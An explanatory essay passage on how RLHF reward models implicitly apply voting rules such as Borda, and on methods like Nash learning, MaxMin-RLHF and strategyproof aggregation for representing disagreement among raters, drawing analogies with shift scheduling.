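Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. To find the scores that best match the data, the developers minimize a loss, summed over all recorded comparisons:

Σ log(1 + e^−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))

A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the winner's score is 3 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if the winner's score is 3 points lower.

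When the developers then train the language model to score well, a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The formula has one set of scores for everybody. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, the fit treats them as a single person who sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical" user, whose preferences may not match those of anyone who took part.

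### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst, and 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If the developers compare every pair equally often, the answers win the following shares of their comparisons:

| | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
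| *c* | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Minimizing the loss gives scores of 0 for *a*, 0.31 for *b* and −1.24 for *c*. The fitted model therefore ranks *b* first and predicts that 58% of people would prefer *b* to *a*, although 60% actually prefer *a* to *b*.

This is the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted this way always ranks answers by the Borda rule, provided it can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s on ranking tournament players.

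The proof starts at the lowest possible loss, where a tiny change to any one score does not change the loss. For each answer, this happens only when the model's predicted average win rate equals the average in the data. In the example, the model predicts that *a* beats *b* 42% of the time and *c* 78% of the time, which averages 60%, matching the data. An answer's predicted average also rises whenever its score rises, so the answer with the higher average win rate in the data must have the higher score.

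If the developers drop *c*, only the comparison between *a* and *b* remains, and *a* wins with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about *a* or *b*, and *c* never had much chance of winning. One of the conditions in Arrow's theorem rules this out by requiring that the order of two options depend only on how people order those two.

Choosing *b* may be reasonable, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while *a* is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours compromises that no group strongly objects to, and that its critics think this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. A developer might well want a compromise on a divisive political question and something more distinctive in a short story. But the standard procedure applies the same rule to both, and few developers would think of fitting the scores as choosing a voting rule.

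Small decisions in the procedure can change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the example, *a* then comes first because it beats both other answers. Replacing the votes this way produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

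The last stage of training can also turn a small lead into a very large one. In the idealized case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*s*·*r*), where *s* is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Suppose the model started out giving *a*, *b* and *c* equally often. With *s* = 1, it gives *b* 51% of the time and *a* 38%. With *s* = 10, it gives *b* 95% of the time and *a* only 5%, even though most people prefer *a* to *b*.

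As with shift requests, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If just over a third of those who like *a* best pretend to prefer *c* to *b*, *b*'s average win rate falls below 0.6 and *a* comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who judge answers have this incentive in general. A paid judge who will never use the model may not care enough to misreport, but an organized group that wanted to shift a chatbot's politics might do so.

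### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, with slightly different wording or order. Under the Borda rule, these extra versions can change which answer wins. Suppose the developers' data contain four wordings of *a*, which people like equally, and one each of *b* and *c*. Each wording of *a* wins 60% of its comparisons with *b* and *c* and half of those with the other wordings, an average of 54%. Most of *b*'s comparisons are now with versions of *a*, which lowers its average from 70% to 52%. So *a* wins, even though the extra wordings add no information about what people want.

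Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward fitting has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. They also tested it on answers that language models had written to a single prompt. Other language models compared the answers, and the researchers fitted neural networks to these comparisons with and without extra near-copies. The near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the scores from a modified method that gives less weight to answers resembling many others. The test was small and used simulated judges, but it showed that the problem also occurs in trained networks.

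Rosters don't have this problem in the same form, because a scheduler can't add duplicate days to the week. But the set of possible answers depends on which model generated them and how the developers filtered them.

### Overruling a unanimous view

The Borda rule never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less, but a real reward model can. The model has to calculate scores from features of the text so that it can also score answers nobody has compared, which means it can't set each answer's score independently.

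*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score by a weighted sum of features. It proves that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can produce a ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. The ranking can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when another available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

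An example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this can happen. Two-thirds of people care only about how detailed an answer is, and one-third care only about how simple it is. They compare every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Detail | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| R | 4 | 1 |
| S | 5 | 0 |

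Everyone prefers Q to P because Q is slightly more detailed and slightly simpler. But the best-fitting weights are about +0.07 for detail and −0.27 for simplicity, so Q gets a lower score than P.

The negative weight on simplicity comes from the other comparisons. Two-thirds of people prefer S to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P, so the scores should differ by a similar, moderate amount in each pair. R has four more points of detail than P, while S has only one more than R. Detail alone would therefore make the gap between R and P four times the gap between S and R, which matches the votes badly. R is also one point less simple than P, and S is one point less simple than R, so a negative weight on simplicity adds the same amount to both gaps and matches the votes better. It also puts Q and P in the wrong order, but their features are so similar that this hardly affects the loss.

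More flexible reward models can still fail in this way. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights. Their results also apply to models trained on written principles, where each principle is treated as a voter. Such a model could score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. They found that unanimity holds for the simple weighted sums, under some assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, which real data are unlikely to do.

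This doesn't mean that chatbots routinely overrule unanimous judgments. The examples need carefully placed answers, and the proofs take the features as given, whereas large reward models learn them during training. There is some evidence of the problem outside constructed examples. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a different way to fit weighted sums that produced fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than Bradley–Terry did. The work used both synthetic and real preference data.

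### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Say 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 20 points each because they learn that they can afford to go. Including it would gain users an average of 3.2 points. But the comparisons show only that 80% prefer the answer without it, so training makes the chatbot less likely to mention the grants.

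Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average of people's true scores from pooled comparisons, even with just two people, two answers and unlimited data. Suppose one person's scores put the first answer 20 points ahead, and another's put the second answer 10 points ahead. The first answer has the higher average score, but under the Bradley–Terry formula both people choose their favourite practically every time, so the votes split evenly. The votes would also split evenly if the leads were 10 and 20 points instead, even though the second answer would then have the higher average.

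Comparisons can also hide conflicts within one person. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that someone torn between two important values may pick an answer almost arbitrarily if the form doesn't let them say they can't decide. People also care about the whole pattern of decisions, such as not always placing the burden on the same group, and no single comparison can express that. If a manager asked the staff each month whether Chloe should work the bad Sunday, a majority might say yes every time, even if everyone thought it unfair for her to work every bad Sunday that year.

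### How much welfare can be lost?

If comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, a model trained on them may leave people worse off than the best possible model would. Distortion measures how much worse, in the worst case, by dividing the best model's average utility by the trained model's. A distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half the average utility that the best model would give them. Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion for people whose utilities for each answer lie between 0 and 1.

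The result depends on *β*, which measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. Someone who values one answer *d* more than another picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)). When *β* is low, people often pick the answer they value less, but they do so less often when the gap is large, so developers can learn something from their choices about how much they care. When *β* is high, people pick the answer they prefer almost every time, whether they care a little or a lot. Developers then get less information about strength of preference, which is why distortion rises with *β*.

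| *β* | Chance of picking the better answer, gap of 0.1 | Same, gap of 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The fourth column comes from a formula that Gölz and colleagues proved for the case where each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers:

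(*β*/2) · (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*)

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose *β* = 10 and 31.6% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 68.4% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The larger group's weak preferences exactly offset the smaller group's strong ones, so every pair of answers splits the vote 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.316 and the others only 0.068, but the data can't be used to tell them apart. With many answers, any method will almost certainly pick one that is less than a quarter as good as the special answer.

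The last column assumes that the developers don't limit how far training moves the model from its starting point, so that it always gives the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues first proved that distortion is then at most the square of the number in the fourth column, or 25 for *β* = 10. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) later proved that it is also at most twice that number. The table shows whichever limit is lower. Standard training can't do much better than this when *β* is large, because its distortion is then at least about *β*. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion possible, about half as much.

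Real training does limit how far the model can move, which makes the worst case for standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. Their example, roughly, has three answers and *β* = 10. Nearly everyone values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, but two people in 10,000 value *b* at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all the comparisons are against *c*, which nearly always wins. Because of the few people who prefer *b*, it loses very slightly less often than *a* and so gets a higher score. If the original model almost never produced *c* and training can't change that enough, the choice is between *a* and *b*. Training then favors *b*, even though the average utility of *a* is about 500 times higher.

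This failure can happen only when the comparison data are very different from what the model can say. Developers can avoid that mismatch by comparing answers that the model produces, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion could be then. They also show that distortion can have no limit, even for a fixed *β*, if the method for choosing pairs makes some pairings much more common than others.

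All these figures are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against ratings they had held back. With Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so that group could have had 28% more utility from the best single policy for its members. But choosing between coffees is much simpler than choosing between answers about religion or abortion.

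### Whose views do trained models reflect?

The theorems describe ideal training, usually with unlimited comparisons and often one prompt at a time. Experiments on actual models instead measure which groups' opinions the models' answers resemble.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models on multiple-choice survey questions. It converted each model's scores for the answers into a distribution of opinions and compared this with the opinions of different demographic groups. Some groups' opinions matched better than others', and the groups ranked in much the same order for every reward model. So a user whose views one reward model represents badly can't expect another to represent them much better. The similar rankings would be surprising if developers' mistakes were independent, and suggest common causes such as similar training text or judges.

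The choice of judges affects how a model behaves. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares versions of a model trained on feedback from different groups. Training on feedback from liberals produced higher scores for emotional awareness than training on feedback from conservatives (a difference of 0.049, p = 0.010), and feedback from White participants produced higher scores than feedback from Black participants (0.046, p = 0.001). Training on women's feedback made the model less toxic than training on men's (a difference of 0.035, p = 0.002). The effects were limited to the quality that people had judged. For example, women's feedback about toxicity had no significant effect on emotional awareness. A developer who recruits judges mostly from one group will therefore get a different model, whichever voting rule the training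 implicitly applies.

Language models increasingly judge text in place of people, and two studies from 2026 examined models in this role. *The Ghost Annotator* compared models with human judges in content moderation. On three of the four datasets used to profile the models, their judgments were furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth, the pattern varied by model.

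Telling a model whose views to represent doesn't always work. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 11 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, giving a model a group's demographic profile moved its ratings closer to that group's actual ratings, and this held for every group. After tuning, the profile still helped for White people, men, and people with a high school or college education. It made the match worse for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees, because the models exaggerated or invented differences based on stereotypes. Instruction tuning often includes RLHF but also other training, so this result doesn't show that learning from comparisons caused the harm.

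None of these four studies shows how much the voting rule contributes. A model may be closer to one group's views because that group wrote more of the model's initial training text, because more of the judges belonged to that group, or because of how training combined conflicting judgments. To isolate the last cause, researchers could keep the model, judges and prompts the same and change only which answers the judges compare. If adding an answer like *c*, which hardly anyone wants, moved the trained model from *a* to *b*, the Borda rule would be the likely reason.

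## How can a model be trained to respect disagreement?

Suppose 50% of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want more but with exemptions, and 20% want no change. If one of them asks a chatbot whether the city should have more car-free streets, the chatbot could respect this disagreement in several ways. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three aims that researchers still use:

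- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from whatever perspective the user chooses, such as giving priority to people who can't walk far.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. Over many conversations, it would favour many more car-free streets half the time.

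Overton pluralism suits advice, because the user can weigh the views. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and listing a fringe view beside a well-supported one creates a false balance. Steerable pluralism suits writing assistants and other tools that people customize, but a model may answer with a stereotype of the group it is meant to represent. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but less useful to a resident who asks once and has a one-in-five chance of hearing only the case for no change. A distributional model also repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a chatbot with users worldwide has no obvious population to match.

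Sorensen and colleagues presented early evidence that standard training makes the spread of models' answers less like the spread of views in a population. Lake and colleagues (2024) replied in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing unhelpful text and from putting several views into one longer answer instead of spreading them across different answers.

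### Checking whether a model succeeds

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), whose *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* is the source of the car-free streets example, add that a developer must say whose views count. A model can match a country's average and still be wrong about every group in it. If a country has equal numbers of young and old people, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old favour a policy, a model that reverses these figures still gets the national average of 50% right.

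Each aim also needs its own test. For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani measure coverage (the share of people's views that the model mentions) and validity (the share of the model's views that people actually hold). If residents hold four views and the model lists six, three of which residents actually hold, its coverage is 75% and its validity 50%. Without the validity measure, a model could improve its score by listing opinions nobody holds. A test of steering has to check that the answer moves closer to what the group in question really thinks, not just away from the model's usual answer.

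Few studies meet this standard. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026, and only 29 specified both an aim and a real population to compare with. Several of the 29 had more than one aim or population, giving 38 combinations of the two. Eighteen combinations concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism. The studies behind those four did not check whether a model covered the views of a particular country or group.

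Current models often handle disagreement badly. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. The models dealt with the difficulty properly in only 13.7% of responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The researchers wrote the prompts to expose such failures, so models probably do better in ordinary conversations.

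Developers can train a model directly for Overton pluralism. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used one model to summarize the answers of several others trained on different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several views by itself. Most other methods change how training represents or combines the comparisons.

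### A range of scores instead of one

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their proof about the Borda rule, gives each answer a range of possible scores, each with a probability. The developers fit these probabilities so that a score drawn at random for one answer beats a score drawn at random for another as often as voters preferred the first answer to the second.

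In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three answers *a*, *b*, *c* and 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The votes fit perfectly if *a* scores 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, while *b* always scores 2 and *c* always scores 1. The wide range for *a* shows that it is divisive. A cautious developer could then judge answers by the low end of their range and choose *b*. The averages are less informative. Here *b* averages 2 and *a* averages 1.8, but the votes would fit just as well if *a*'s high score were 4, which would raise its average to 2.4.

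A wide range can also come from raters (the people who compare answers) who aren't sure what they think. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined ratings of how harmful prompts were. The least consistent raters were systematically more permissive than the most consistent ones. Using only the consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent ones changed it on 11. So a developer who treats every disagreement as a difference in values may give weight to answers that the same people would change if asked again.

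*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution of how strongly people feel. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a fixed sensitivity, then calculates how likely a person is to choose the higher-scoring answer. MixDPO averages this probability over many sensitivities and learns how they are spread. For example, with a gap of 2 and a sensitivity of 1, the probability is 88%. If half the sensitivities are 0.1 and half are 1.9, their average is still 1, but the probability falls to 76%.

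Imai and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B and Llama3.2-1B with three sets of human comparisons, and report that Pythia's overall performance improved by 11.2 points. On PRISM, a dataset from more than 1,500 people chosen to capture different values, Pythia also fitted the preferences of demographic subgroups better on average, without fitting the full set of comparisons any worse. Both models are small by current standards. The method also applies the same spread of sensitivities to every comparison, so it can't represent a low-income student caring more about Pell Grants than a well-off user does.

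### Separate reward models for groups

A more direct approach keeps conflicting preferences separate. Developers group raters by demographics or by similar answers, then fit a reward model to each group. These models can serve any of the three aims. The system can show each group's best answer, let the user pick a group, or choose a group at random with probability proportional to its size.

Halpern and colleagues propose a method that skips the sorting. It looks for a small set of reward models whose votes split the same way as the raters' votes. In the example, the only solution is the true one, with 60% of the weight on a model that ranks *a*, *b*, *c* and 40% on one that ranks *b*, *c*, *a*. Sometimes the votes fit more than one solution. If every pair splits 50–50, the raters may form two equal camps with opposite rankings, or six equal groups, one for each possible ranking.

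Wu and Bodhwani warn that a reward model found this way may predict votes well without representing a real community. The weights also matter, because if a developer gives every model equal weight, splitting one group into two doubles its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

Fitting more groups also takes more data, and human judgments are expensive. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) therefore selects comparisons for people to judge based on the expected effect on welfare across different kinds of user, and leaves the rest to an AI judge.

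### Protecting the worst-off group

Once each group has its own reward model, developers can apply the min-max rule from scheduling. With rewards instead of penalties, this means maximizing the lowest group's reward, and Chakraborty and colleagues introduced a method for it in 2024 called MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose the two groups in the example value the answers as follows:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
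| The 60% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| The 40% | 0 | 10 | 6 |

If the model always gives *b*, the majority is worse off, scoring 6 to the minority's 10. Sometimes giving *a* raises the majority's score. At 29% *a* and 71% *b*, both groups average about 7.1, and neither can gain without the other losing.

This calculation ignores group size. If the second group were only 4% of users, the rule would still choose the same mixture, and the other 96% would average 7.1 instead of a possible 10. That may be right when a group faces serious harm, but it seems excessive for a difference in taste. The result also assumes that the two groups' scores are comparable. If the smaller group's scores were all twice as large, the model would give *a* 58% of the time.

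A less extreme option is to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this is the same as maximizing a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the example, a minimum of 6.5 leads to 12.5% *a* and 87.5% *b*, which is the same as counting the 60% as 71%.

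Wojtowicz and colleagues applied such minimums to 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers for the Community Alignment dataset. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, then calculated how people would fare under different rules. Both standard training and maximizing the average left some people worse off than a model that chose between answers at random. Setting a minimum prevented losses beyond the chosen level, but raising it lowered the average. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

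### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning uses majority margins, without groups or scores. The margin of one answer over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. In the example, *a* has a margin of 0.2 over both *b* and *c*, and *b* has a margin of 1 over *c*.

A maximal lottery gives each possible answer a probability of being chosen. On average, at least as many people prefer an answer drawn from this lottery as prefer one drawn from any other set of probabilities. For a single prompt, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, Nash learning aims at exactly this lottery. In practice, the model plays against versions of itself, and training rewards it for answers that people would prefer to its opponent's.

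When one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always gives that answer. In the example it always gives *a*, which 40% of people rank last. It would still always give *a* if the majority were 51%.

The lottery mixes answers only when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers *a*, *b*, *c*, 35% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and 25% rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Majorities then prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. The maximal lottery gives *a* 50% of the time, *b* 20% and *c* 30%. Even here, it doesn't match people's first choices, since it gives *b* less often than *c* although 35% of people rank *b* first and only 25% rank *c* first.

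Reward models handle such circles poorly because they must rank the answers. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the winner depends on which comparisons the developers collected. For example, if they compare only *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, *a* gets the highest score, although most people prefer *c* to *a*.

With the scores from the last example, the rules compare as follows:

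| Rule | Share of *a* | Share of *b* | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0% | 100% | 6 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Highest average, with a minimum of 6.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 6.5 | 8.75 | 7.4 |
| Highest score for the worst-off group | 29% | 71% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Match the spread of first choices | 60% | 40% | 8.4 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 6 |

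Nash learning does worst here even though it has the best possible guarantee on distortion. That guarantee concerns the worst case when a method sees only pooled comparisons, whereas the first three rules use scores that such comparisons don't reveal. Nash learning is guaranteed to achieve at least about 2/*β* of the best possible average utility when *β*, which measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer, is large. With *β* = 10, that is about a fifth. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee still holds with the penalty for drifting, if one compares the result with the best model that drifts no further.

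The guarantee no longer holds if people always pick their favourite. Suppose the 60% value *a* at 0.01 and everything else at 0, while the 40% value *b* at 1 and everything else at 0. Nash learning still picks *a*, which has an average utility of 0.006, although *b* would give 0.4. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average utility and doesn't protect the 40%.

Nash learning still has advantages over the Borda rule. In the 60/40 example, dropping *c* or adding exact copies of *a* wouldn't change the winner, though near-copies can change a maximal lottery in other cases. I think Nash learning is best seen as a careful way to follow the majority. When there is a clear majority, a developer who wants to respect disagreement needs another method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work connecting Nash learning and MaxMin-RLHF to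 social choice is not yet settled practice.

### Why one comparison per person isn't enough

Halpern and colleagues give an example of the information egalitarian rules need. One answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare favours the first answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

If each person makes only one comparison, a 50–50 split can come from general indifference or from strong, opposing views. Collecting single comparisons from more people doesn't help, because these populations produce the same data.

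A second comparison from each person can separate indifferent people from those with strong preferences. Suppose raters judge the same pair twice, some time apart. Indifferent people give the same answer both times in half the cases. People with a strong preference, who pick their favourite 95% of the time, give the same answer in about 90% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). Comparisons of two different pairs can also show which preferences go together in the same person.

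Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what share of the population holds each set of preferences. Developers could then optimize any measure of welfare. The proofs assume that each person's scores are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and that people either follow the Bradley–Terry formula or always pick their favourite. The proofs also require further conditions on the structure of the problem. Under different assumptions, asking people to choose the best of three answers can also reveal nearly all of this information.

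Developers would have to record which comparisons came from the same person, because anonymous pooling loses this information. They would also have to interpret inconsistent answers correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who keeps changing their mind has a weak preference, but that person may be tired, or may care a great deal about a question they find hard. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

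### Raters who answer strategically

Methods that give conflicting preferences more influence can also give raters more reason to lie. If the 60% say *b* is worth nothing to them, the rule that protects the worst-off group will choose *a* 50% of the time instead of 29%. Their true average rises from 7.1 to 8, and the other group's falls to 5.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximizes average reward are both open to such manipulation. In their example for the second method, two raters each care about only one feature of an answer, say detail for the first and warmth for the second. Answer P has half a point of each, while Q has 0.75 points of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, P wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like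 detail, the warmth ratings cancel out and Q wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in general, a fully strategyproof method, meaning one where raters can never gain by misreporting their preferences, can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare when there are *k* raters. With 100 raters, that is 1%. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce disastrous outcomes for everyone else.

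Their own method settles for making lies nearly useless. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much weight that rater gives to each feature.
2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

Taking the median of raters' weights makes exaggeration pointless. Suppose three raters give detail a weight of −1, 0.2 and 0.8. If the third claims a weight of 5, the average rises from 0 to 1.4, but the median stays at 0.2.

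With *d* features and *n* comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. This maximum also depends on how well the comparisons cover what the model might do. The result assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which fails if, for instance, more detailed answers are always less simple.

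This method gives up welfare at most roughly proportional to √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average, and shrinks as more raters join. The second reflects errors in the estimates, and grows with the number of raters unless each makes many more comparisons. If one ignores constants and differences in coverage, the two terms are equal when *n* = *k*³, so 100 raters would each need to make a million comparisons. No rater will make that many, but the formula is an upper limit, and the method may need far fewer in practice.

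Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic about full strategyproofness. They prove that when a model faces many choices between two answers, holding a separate vote on each choice is strategyproof. Only the direction of a vote counts, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. Following a randomly chosen person on each choice is also strategyproof, and developers can build the resulting probabilities into a single model. In the worst case, where a few people feel strongly and most people weakly prefer the opposite, this random rule can also lose nearly all the possible welfare. But this pattern didn't arise in data on language-model answers, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, and the loss was limited.

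They even prove that standard training is strategyproof if raters always pick their favourite and the model later faces the same mix of choices as in training. In the earlier example, some people who liked *a* best pretended to prefer *c* to *b*. Whether that lie helps them depends on how the model uses its scores. If it chooses between two answers at a time, with the probabilities it has learned, the lie makes it choose *a* over *b* more often, but also *c* over *b*, which harms the liars at least as much as the first effect helps them. If further training makes the model always give the top-scoring answer, *c* never appears and the lie does them no harm. The result therefore offers little assurance about a chatbot that developers have trained hard to maximize its score.

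Another approach is to reward accuracy. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider navigation apps whose users judge which of two traffic reports is right. The platform later checks the reports against road sensors and gives more weight to the users who were correct. Hao and Duan prove that users then do best by reporting honestly, and that the platform's total shortfall, compared with always trusting the most accurate user, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero. The median does worse here because it never gives the most accurate user full weight. But rewarding accuracy only works when someone can eventually check the answer, so it can't be used for questions such as whether a city should close a road to cars.

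## Which lessons from scheduling carry over to AI alignment?

A roster gives each person their own shifts, so Amira can have Saturday off and Joan can have Sunday. Developers can't divide up most of a chatbot's behaviour like this. If they train a model to stay neutral about abortion, it stays neutral with everyone, including people who think neutrality is wrong.

Some measures of fairness are useless when everyone shares one model. The model is always envy-free, however much some users dislike it, because everyone gets the same thing. Balance does not apply either, because there is no workload to divide. The sum, the min-max rule and Nash welfare still apply, since they can be calculated from just a number for how well each person fares.

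Personalised models turn some of this shared behaviour back into separate shares for each user. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change. If Amira wants blunt answers and Joan wants gentle ones, both can get what they want without an aggregation rule, and neither gains by exaggerating.

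Personalisation doesn't help when one person's settings affect someone else. If Amira's assistant writes to Joan to ask for a swap, Joan has a stake in how much it may pressure her. Somebody also has to decide which settings users may change, and that decision applies to everyone. Wu and Bodhwani add that a system can predict one user's preferences accurately without representing the disagreement in a population.

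The people involved differ too. A ward manager knows all 20 nurses, hears from them every month and can ask Joan what she meant. The nurse who makes a request also lives with the result. A rater, by contrast, may compare a few answers for pay, stay anonymous and never use the model.

Finally, shift requests mostly concern the nurse's own life, while judgments of AI answers often concern how a model should treat other people. Suppose ten people judge whether a chatbot should explain how to get contraception. One needs the information and would gain 5 points of utility from the explanation. Six don't need it but disapprove of others having it, so they would each lose 1 point. The other three don't mind. The total is −1, so a program that maximizes total utility would withhold the information. If it counted only what people want for themselves, the total would be +5, and it would provide the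 information.

Ignoring all judgments about other people would go too far, though. A rater may object to a chatbot's advice on drug doses because it could kill someone, and developers need to hear that objection. Developers therefore have to ask why a rater prefers one answer, while a ward manager rarely needs to ask why someone wants Saturday off.

### Naming the rule

The lesson that depends least on the differences between scheduling and AI alignment is to state which aggregation rule a system uses, because every system that makes one decision for several people has one.

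Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what language models do when nobody names the rule. Each model saw two people's ratings of five options and had to recommend one option for both. In one case the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person typing | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
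| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total. The min-max rule favours D, because its less satisfied person is better off than under any other option.

Du used 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings. In one version of the prompt, the user only asked for a recommendation. In another, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences and, if reasonable approaches led to different choices, to ask. In a third, the user let the model choose a reasonable approach.

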